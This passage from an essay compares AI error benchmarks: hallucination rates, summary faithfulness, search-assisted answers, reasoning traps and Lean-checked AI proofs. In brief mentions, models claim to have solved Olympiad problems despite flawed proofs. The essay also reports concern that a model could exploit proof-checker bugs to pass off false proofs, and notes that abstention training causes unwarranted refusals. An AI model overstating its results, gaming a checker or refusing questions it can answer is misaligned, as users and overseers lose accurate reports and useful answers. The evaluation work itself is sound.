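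The same arithmetic gives clearer results for the following year. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracy and rate, again leaving out partly right answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is also calculated, using its accuracy and index.

| Model | Reported | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong ÷ answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
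| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026, new questions | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and Artificial Analysis gives the same accuracy. GPT-5.5 had a worse hallucination rate than GPT-5, yet it gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers because it knew many more of the answers. It still almost always guessed when it didn't know the answer, despite being instructed not to. The hallucination rate reflects only this guessing, so it doesn't show the drop in wrong answers.

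Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, but this amounts to only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions. Fable 5.1 also gave about two more right answers per hundred, so its index was level with Fable 5's.

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the test to 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with the old version, but most models score lower on the new one, so an easier test is unlikely to explain why Fable 5.2 gave so few wrong answers. When the original test launched in November 2025, even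 the model with the best index, Claude 4.1 Opus, had given about 31 wrong answers per hundred.

### Three rates for one model

Sources give three different hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, gave 48% in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave 55% at launch, and Artificial Analysis gave 63.6% in September.

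Several changes could have contributed. In August Artificial Analysis replaced the model that marks the answers, and the new one may distinguish "wrong" from "partly right" differently. Anthropic also sends requests flagged by its safety filters to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 for its launch in June, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. Whatever the cause, if one model's rate can vary by almost 16 points, a gap of five or ten points between two models means little unless the same tester measured both in the same way.

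Much larger gaps, like those in the blog's June figures, are harder to dismiss. The rates range from 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The blog concludes that huge models "simply did not learn how to say 'I don't know'". Larger models do seem to know more, since Artificial Analysis generally finds that larger open models are more accurate, but size doesn't determine how often a model declines to answer. The three lowest rates on the current board are 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

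Google's models have changed most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then fell to 50%. Better knowledge alone can't explain a fall from about 90% to 4% in a year, even allowing for a change of questions. Google must have trained the newer models to decline far more often, which supports the view that guessing results largely from how developers train and grade their models.

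Other developers have moved the opposite way. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain. Its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's.

### "4.2% of the time"

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% hallucination rate is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Its wrong answers were a far smaller share of all questions, although *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time".

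Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore missed at most 55 questions in a hundred, and gave wrong answers to at most 4.2% of those, or 2.3. Its index is also no higher than 64, since three versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places with scores of 64 to 67, so it can't have got more than about 66% right. Within these limits, it gave wrong answers to one or two questions in a hundred and no full answer to between a third and just over half.

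The headline therefore made the model seem more error-prone than it was, and left out how often it declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 gave at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about ten more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is large enough relative to the benefit of a right one. The minimum ratio is between about 1.25 and 3.5, depending on Gemini 4 Carbon's true accuracy.

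This misreading is common. Voss also writes, citing Stanford's AI Index, that Grok 4.2 "still hallucinated on roughly 22%" of complex questions, but that figure too leaves out the questions the model got right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, yet gives one model 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which under that definition would add up to 142%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly explains the rate as meaning that the model almost always bluffs when it doesn't know something.

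Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, an influential ranking, now gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, model A from the invented example would gain by answering a question it had declined only if it was at least 89% sure of its answer, and model C only if it was at least 44% sure. Guessing no longer always raises a model's score, but the confidence a model needs depends on its other answers, which is a strange property for a scoring rule.

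### Summarising a supplied document

A model that summarises a document has the facts in its input, so gaps in its knowledge should matter less. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has published a leaderboard for this task since 2023. Each model must summarise the same documents using only what they contain, and a classifier trained for this checks whether each summary agrees with its source. The rate is the share of summaries that fail this check. A true statement that isn't in the document should count as an error, like the remark that Dresden is the capital of Saxony.

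In early 2025 these rates looked very low. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the well-known models, failed on 0.7% of summaries. Reasoning training did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek built it from.

In November 2025 Vectara replaced its set of about a thousand short documents for testing summaries with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The new Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of them, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all failed on more than 10%. The reported failure rates rose more than tenfold within a year, but the new documents were longer and harder, so the rise doesn't show that the models' summaries got worse.

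By July 2026, according to Voss, the board showed 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from the French company Mistral, and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash was over a year old and cheap to run, so neither age nor price is a good guide to this kind of error. One possible reason is that models trained to reason add conclusions that the document doesn't state. Those additions may be useful for analysis, but they are errors in a summary that is meant to be faithful.

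Vectara's classifier, like any automatic judge, can also be wrong. A difference of a percentage point or two between two models may be due to how their writing styles affect the classifier.

### With a search engine or database

Legal publishers were among the first to market search as a way to eliminate confabulation. Their research tools look up cases and statutes in a database, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three such tools and to GPT-4 without a database. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

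GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on 17% each. The lookup reduced hallucinations, but not enough to make the tools reliable without checking.

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law both hallucinated in 17% of their replies, but Lexis+ AI was far more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately. Practical Law answered only about a fifth accurately, because more than 60% of its replies were refusals or incomplete. Excluding refusals and incomplete replies, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 46% of Practical Law's were hallucinated. These results are for products from 2024, all of which have since changed.

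When a model looks up cases in a database, the search may return the wrong case, or the model may misstate the right one. Better searching helps only with the first problem.

Search on the open web has the same weaknesses. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

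That 45% includes more than false answers, though it is often quoted as a rate of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems, which included outdated information as well as invented details. The 20% is the closest figure to a confabulation rate, but it is still somewhat too broad. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing.

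*HalluHard* (2026) measures the effect of search more directly, by testing the same model with and without it. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with follow-up questions, and requires the model to cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge retrieves the sources and checks whether they support what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any model tested.

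Web search halved the rate to 30%, which is still very high for a strong model. The questions are deliberately difficult, and an early mistake can carry over into the answers to follow-up questions. In many of the remaining errors, the model cited a real source that did not support its claim. These errors are harder to spot than invented references, because looking up the title doesn't expose them.

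Models make fewer errors on short factual questions when they can search. The AI company Oumi tested the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), 85% were accurate in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and 91% were accurate in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Oumi used 4,326 searches, exactly the number of questions in SimpleQA, so it probably used that set. If it did, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 71% on SimpleQA without search suggests that search removed around two-thirds of the failures. The comparison is rough because AI Overviews may have used a different version of Gemini 3.

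The data scientist David Bader told The Deep View that the remaining errors amount to "misinformation operating at industrial scale", since so many people use Google. He is right that a small error rate can mislead many people, but multiplying 9% by the number of Google searches wouldn't show how many false answers Google gives. OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions because they were difficult for its models, and most people search for easier things.

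### Where the errors have fallen

Companies' own tests also show large improvements with search. For its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested models with web access on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. With reasoning, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% of o3's. This test is closer to everyday use than PersonQA, but OpenAI chose the prompts and the method of checking.

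Google DeepMind (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on FACTS, its set of factuality benchmarks. The newer model's error rate was 35% lower on closed-book questions and 55% lower on questions where the model could search. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the fifteen models tested, but that score was only 68.8%, and models did worst on questions about images. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate stayed at 88% between the same two models. Both the closed-book improvement and the unchanged hallucination rate can be true because Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly but was no more likely to decline the ones it couldn't.

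The table lists comparisons in which the tester used the same or a similar method both times. For the BBC row, the BBC compared its own set of answers from the larger news study with a study it had published in February 2025.

| Setting | Comparison | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers per 100 questions | 25% |
| Closed-book | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
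| Web search | BBC, four assistants, answers with a significant problem (51% to 37%) | 27% |
| Web search | Oumi, AI Overviews, inaccurate answers (15% to 9%) | 40% |
| Web search | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 55% |
| Web search | OpenAI, o3 to GPT-5, responses with a major error (22% to 4.8%) | 78% |

Errors fell in both settings, and generally fell more with search. That makes sense, because a model that searches can improve without memorising more facts, by learning to write better queries, choose better pages and read them more carefully. But the rows come from different tests and periods, so only the two from Google DeepMind allow a direct comparison between the settings. There is no comparable figure for summaries of supplied documents, because Vectara changed its test documents and its earlier and later rates can't be compared.

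PersonQA is the clear exception. OpenAI's models got worse on it between o1 and o3, only months before GPT-5 did much better than o3 on realistic prompts. Even when models improve over a year or two, a single release can confabulate more than its predecessor, especially when the developer trains it mainly for mathematics and programming.

Whether the choice of model matters more than the year depends on the measure. For the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the model usually matters more. The rate for OpenAI's leading model changed by five points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while rates for models available in mid-2026 ranged from 17% for one version of Grok 4.20 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among current models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are more than 50 points apart. Google's drop from 88% to 4% is the only change over time of similar size. In the news study, too, the gap between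 Gemini and the other assistants was much larger than the improvement the BBC had measured since its earlier study.

The number of wrong answers fell more over time than you would guess from the hallucination rates. On AA-Omniscience, the model with the highest index gave about 31 wrong answers per hundred questions in November 2025 and about 12 a year later, on a test that was harder for most models. A user who kept GPT-5 through that year because newer models had similar hallucination rates would have gotten several times as many false answers as necessary.

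## Reasoning errors

A model makes a reasoning error when it has all the facts a question requires but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose someone sends a chatbot a photograph of a railway timetable and asks whether the 14:40 train will arrive by 15:10. It won't, because the journey takes 35 minutes. If the chatbot reads the departure time and journey time correctly but still says the train will arrive in time, it has made a reasoning error. If it misreads 35 as 25, it has misperceived the image. If it recommends a faster train that doesn't exist, it has confabulated. And if the railway changed its timetable yesterday, the chatbot may get the answer wrong because it lacks the new times.

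A model can give the same wrong answer because it misread a photograph, lacked a fact, or reasoned badly. One way to distinguish these causes is to type the correct figures into the question and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, neither a misread photograph nor a missing fact can explain the error.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a wider definition that includes any response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai would count as reasoning failures under this definition, although reasoning could not have produced the right date.

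### Two physicists and a Nobel Prize

A test has to check the facts and the conclusion separately to distinguish bad reasoning from ignorance. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built such a test, TrapQA, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and picked the pairs with the most similar careers. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short biography that fit both people, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them.

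One question asks whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the model whether each man had received the prize. If the model answers both of these questions correctly but still chooses Einstein, it failed to use facts it had.

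They put 2,925 such questions to four models, each with two settings for how much reasoning it did before answering. Web search was off.

| Model | Reasoning | Chose the wrong scientist | Knew both facts | Wrong when it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
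| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% |

The last column is calculated only from questions on which the model got both separate facts right. With little reasoning, Claude failed on about one in five of these, and these failures made up 61% of all its errors. Longer reasoning removed most of these failures for Claude and DeepSeek, but made little difference for GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. Hu and colleagues point out that Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it wrote the questions.

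Claude gave the right answer on both facts in 61% of its low-reasoning errors, but this figure can include lucky guesses, because a model that doesn't know whether someone won a prize has an even chance of guessing right. If we assume that models always guess at random when they lack a fact, we can estimate the number of lucky guesses from how many errors had one fact wrong and how many had both wrong. On that assumption, Claude knew both facts in about 24% of its low-reasoning errors, so the failure is less common than the 61% suggests but still occurs.

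The researchers also repeated the test with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. The models then made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the error rate in the worst setting was 3.4%. So the models could reliably compare two people, but they made mistakes when they had to recall the deciding fact and apply it in the same step.

Errors of this kind are also hard to detect from the model's uncertainty. On answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Farquhar and colleagues had measured 79% on their own questions. The model tends to name the same wrong scientist each time, so its wrong answers can have low semantic entropy. A program that compared the answer with the two profiles scored 99%, but it was given the facts and the model was not.

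### Kiwis

Two papers from Apple were central to the debate over whether language models reason at all, which was most intense in 2024 and 2025. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, into templates, then changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. These changes shouldn't affect the accuracy of a model that has learned the method.

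Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, as they would if some of the originals had leaked into their training text. But GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point. The paper also stressed how much each model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems. For Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's small models, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Luck alone can produce a gap that large, so the variation is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score will vary by about four points either way, and the best and worst of 50 such sets can easily be 15 points apart.

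The second experiment lowered accuracy more. The researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count, but some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted five. Across the altered problems, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, by about 32 for GPT-4o and by about 65 for the worst small model.

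The question is not limited to large kiwis, so a model that subtracts the five small ones has followed the usual pattern of such questions instead of the meaning of this one. People might make the same mistake, since every number in a school exam question is usually there for a reason, and a child might wonder what the five small kiwis were for. The paper did not test people on the altered problems.

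### Towers

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a researcher can make steadily harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others were a checker-jumping puzzle, a river crossing and a block-restacking game.

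Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than their ordinary counterparts on the easiest puzzles and clearly better on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model had zero accuracy. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

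Marcus wrote about the paper under the headline "A knockout blow for LLMs?" He had argued since his 1998 experiment with binary numbers that neural networks fail on cases too unlike their training examples, and the paper fitted that argument.

The quickest reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with help from Claude. Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but it was correct that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible river-crossing puzzles. In the puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without anyone being left with someone else's bodyguard. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

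Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, too many to list within the output limit, and some models' outputs gave this as the reason for stopping. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, the models produced one. This result is less persuasive, because that program is in many textbooks. The output limit also can't explain the whole collapse, because the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, at around ten per move, and the models could write 64,000.

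Reruns over the following months attributed some of the failures to the test design and some to the models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles. When they used only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

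Accumulated small errors could explain much of that. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete seven disks without an error in 88% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and twelve disks in under 2%. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. Accumulated errors don't explain why the chains of thought got shorter. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) addressed such errors by giving the model the strategy, having it choose one move at a time, and asking repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set margin. A small, non-reasoning OpenAI model then completed 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The model relied on the surrounding software to keep it going, so this doesn't prove that it could have done it alone, but it does show that the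 Apple graphs did not measure a limit on what such models can be used to solve.

### Olympiad proofs

A mathematical proof has to be right in every line, not just reach the right answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested leading reasoning models on the six problems of the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the exam, before the solutions could enter any training data. Experts graded the proofs as they would a student's. Every model in the first round averaged under 5% of the marks. The answers contained unjustified leaps and treated crucial steps as obvious, but almost always stated that the problem was solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released at about the same time, scored around 25% when the researchers added it.

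Four months later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The competition's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

Neither model was on sale. Of the models anyone could use, Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, but it scored about 31% on the same problems, too low for a bronze. Huang and Yang (2025) had the same model write a proof, then repeatedly look for faults and correct them until it found no more. It solved five of the six problems this way. In their first version, they also suggested a general method for two of the problems. The weights were identical in both cases, so the difference came from how much of the model's ability its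 users managed to bring out.

### Three results from the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge put forward in 1991. The conjecture holds that a wave can stay sharply focused only briefly, so that it is far less concentrated at a typical moment than at its peak. Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, the conjecture had been proved only in two dimensions, in 2019. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the models' proof covers every dimension and uses a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The proof was ready on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version followed the next day.

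On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, guiding it with expert knowledge, whereas most of the results OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt.

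Four days later OpenAI settled how many steps a Fourier transform takes in the standard theoretical model. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and every mobile phone uses it. The usual method, in use since 1965, needs about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI put the minimum at about N times the square root of log N. It proved that this many operations are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm, and that no method can use fewer. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that phones won't change, because the theoretical model counts only arithmetic steps and ignores memory, and because the saving for a million samples could be at most a factor of four or five.

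Nobody had written these proofs before, so it is hard to see them as the work of a system that can only repeat reasoning it has seen. But the models that produced them were not reliable. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Because of a sign error, mathematicians soon had to set aside three of the 722 papers OpenAI had published earlier in October.

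### How a proof checker works

None of those three papers came with a computer-checked proof. Around 45% of the 722 came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they sounded.

A model whose proofs are right only once in a thousand attempts can still produce a correct proof reliably if it is paired with a checker that never accepts a false one. The model keeps trying until a proof passes, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. The checker must be extremely strict, because if it accepts even one false proof in a thousand, true and false proofs will pass equally often, and half of what it accepts will be wrong. A language model that grades proofs does accept some false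 ones. It can still help a great deal when the model writing the proofs is often right, as Gemini was in Huang and Yang's loop, but it is a poor filter when correct proofs are rare.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a formal language by hand. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its models had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

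Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves its stated theorem, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that, for positive integers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A careless reader could mistake a proof of the wrong statement for a proof of a famous theorem. This risk applies to about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, because their code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

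Alpöge's proof passed on this count because Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis whose wording experts had vetted. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines in the day after the release, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement word for word. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then went through the proof.

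They used several because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to worry that a model might use one to pass off a false proof. Breitner has not seen a model do this without being asked, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can never accept a false proof. He had it ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis.

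Nobody yet understands the whole proof, whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting its ideas. People make reasoning errors too. On the day Alpöge released the proof, a 940-page draft of a human proof of the same hypothesis also appeared online, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Refereeing a human proof of that length would normally have taken months.

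### What "reasoning flubs" can still mean

At New Year 2025, Marcus predicted "reasoning flubs" in language models. If taken to mean that models would fail at hard reasoning, the prediction held up for about six months. In its weaker sense, it concerns how often a model draws a wrong conclusion from facts it has, including in easy cases, so success on hard problems doesn't refute it. A system can prove a theorem with the help of a strict checker and many attempts, and still get a question about a trailer wrong when it gives a single unchecked answer.

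The trailer example comes from the second half of TrapQA, 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contains the deciding fact. A tester is waiting at an inspection pad to try a trailer's emergency brake switch and check its brake battery, and the model must decide whether the owner should tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The test can't happen without the trailer, but one model recommended walking. In another question, someone has a message for a technician who is busy running the subtitles at a live performance. The sensible choice is to send it over the show's chat, but one model suggested walking up and talking to the technician.

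Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek, with reasoning off, 36.4%. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one model failed. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the rates may well be lower now. The rates also don't show how often people encounter such errors in practice, since every question contains a trap.

Wu and colleagues, who studied the car wash question, went further and kept the questions that made models fail. These questions involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes, among other things. A failure rate on questions selected this way is even weaker evidence of how often models fail in daily use, but it can show that a weakness exists and which models have more of it.

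Scoring can also count errors that the model didn't make, as it did with the impossible river crossings. *Composition Collapse* (2026) looked at questions on which models knew each date but seemed to combine them wrongly. Of 251 apparent failures, 70 came from faults in the format or the marking. Among the 181 real ones, the most common mistake was to put events in the wrong order or on the wrong side of a boundary. In some others, the model declined to combine the dates, replying that it had too little evidence. Training a model to abstain can evidently replace wrong answers with unwarranted abstentions.

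Song and colleagues' survey covers a range of reasoning errors. Earlier information in a prompt interferes with later corrections more in models than in people. Models also change their answers when the options are reordered, and a small change of wording can cause them to make mistakes about what each character in a story believes. Much of the evidence is old, and the survey notes that o1-mini passed many tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs that GPT-3 had failed, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of current models.

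A checker like Lean would help little with most of these questions, because it needs a precise statement to prove and a list of permitted assumptions. To put the car wash question into that form, somebody would have to write down that washing a car requires the car to be present. The answer follows immediately from that assumption, and a model given it would be unlikely to get the question wrong. The difficulty was in recognizing that the assumption mattered, which a checker can't do. Even in mathematics, stating a theorem can take a lot of work. At the time of Buzzard's post, stating the Hodge conjecture required more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those already in the library. Nobody has written the definitions needed to state what counts as a sensible way to interrupt a colleague, and nobody is likely to.

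Some other ordinary work also has partial checks, as programming does with tests. A bookkeeper can check whether the accounts balance, which catches many errors, but accounts can still balance when a payment is in the wrong column.

### Familiar answers and unused abilities

There are two main explanations for why a model that can do hard mathematics fails on a question about a trailer. Marcus and the Apple researchers favour the first, that models match a question to patterns from their training and go wrong when the question departs from those patterns. The second is that models have the ability to answer correctly but don't always use it.

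If the pattern-matching account is correct, a model's wrong answer should be the right answer to a more familiar question. The kiwi problem in *GSM-Symbolic* fits this prediction, as does a more recent experiment. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took problems with a standard method of solution and changed one condition so that the method no longer applied. It calculated in advance the numbers a model would produce if it used the old method anyway, and several models returned exactly those numbers. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations, including the strongest, used the predicted shortcut. Turning on reasoning helped every model but did not lead it to check whether the usual method still applied.

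*When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) found something similar on a small scale, using questions that give a familiar term a new definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro each reverted to the wrong meaning or otherwise failed on one of seven such questions, and Gemini 3 Pro on two. Seven questions are too few to show a meaningful difference between the models.

Hu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this kind of failure. Roughly, it compares how common two associations are in the training text:

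odds of the shortcut answer over the right one ≳ (frequency of the shortcut ÷ frequency of the right association) × (confidence in the shortcut answer ÷ confidence in the right one)

According to the theorem, the model will recommend walking if short distances go with walking far more often than car washes go with driving. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact. The data from Hu and colleagues also count against the simplest version of the idea, because in every setting models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. They should have made more if frequency in the training text were decisive. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific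 links, such as between a person and a prize, matter instead. They may be right, but they could not count the links because they had no access to the training text.

Models can make fewer errors when they are asked differently, which is evidence that they have ability they don't always use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 19% of the questions whose facts it knew, but on under 3% when it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek's errors almost disappeared when it was given the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from below bronze to gold standard with the same weights. These changes would not have given the models the ability if they had lacked it.

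I think this second account is worth keeping for the strong models of 2026, and it is compatible with the first.

Familiar patterns explain which wrong answer a model gives. The model often gets the same question right on a second, slower attempt because it uses its abilities unevenly. Pattern-matching alone cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and as an explanation it fits weaker models better than strong ones. Among the environmental problems whose original version a model could solve, the weakest configuration fell for 36% of the traps and the strongest for 3%.

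If a model lacks a method, its developer has to train it further, and rewording the question will not help. If it has the method but overlooks the condition that calls for it, a user can help immediately, for example by turning on longer reasoning or putting the relevant facts in the prompt. Hu and colleagues propose that a model should name the deciding condition before it answers, then check its answer against facts it has recalled separately, but they have not yet tested this.

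## Being right once and being right every time

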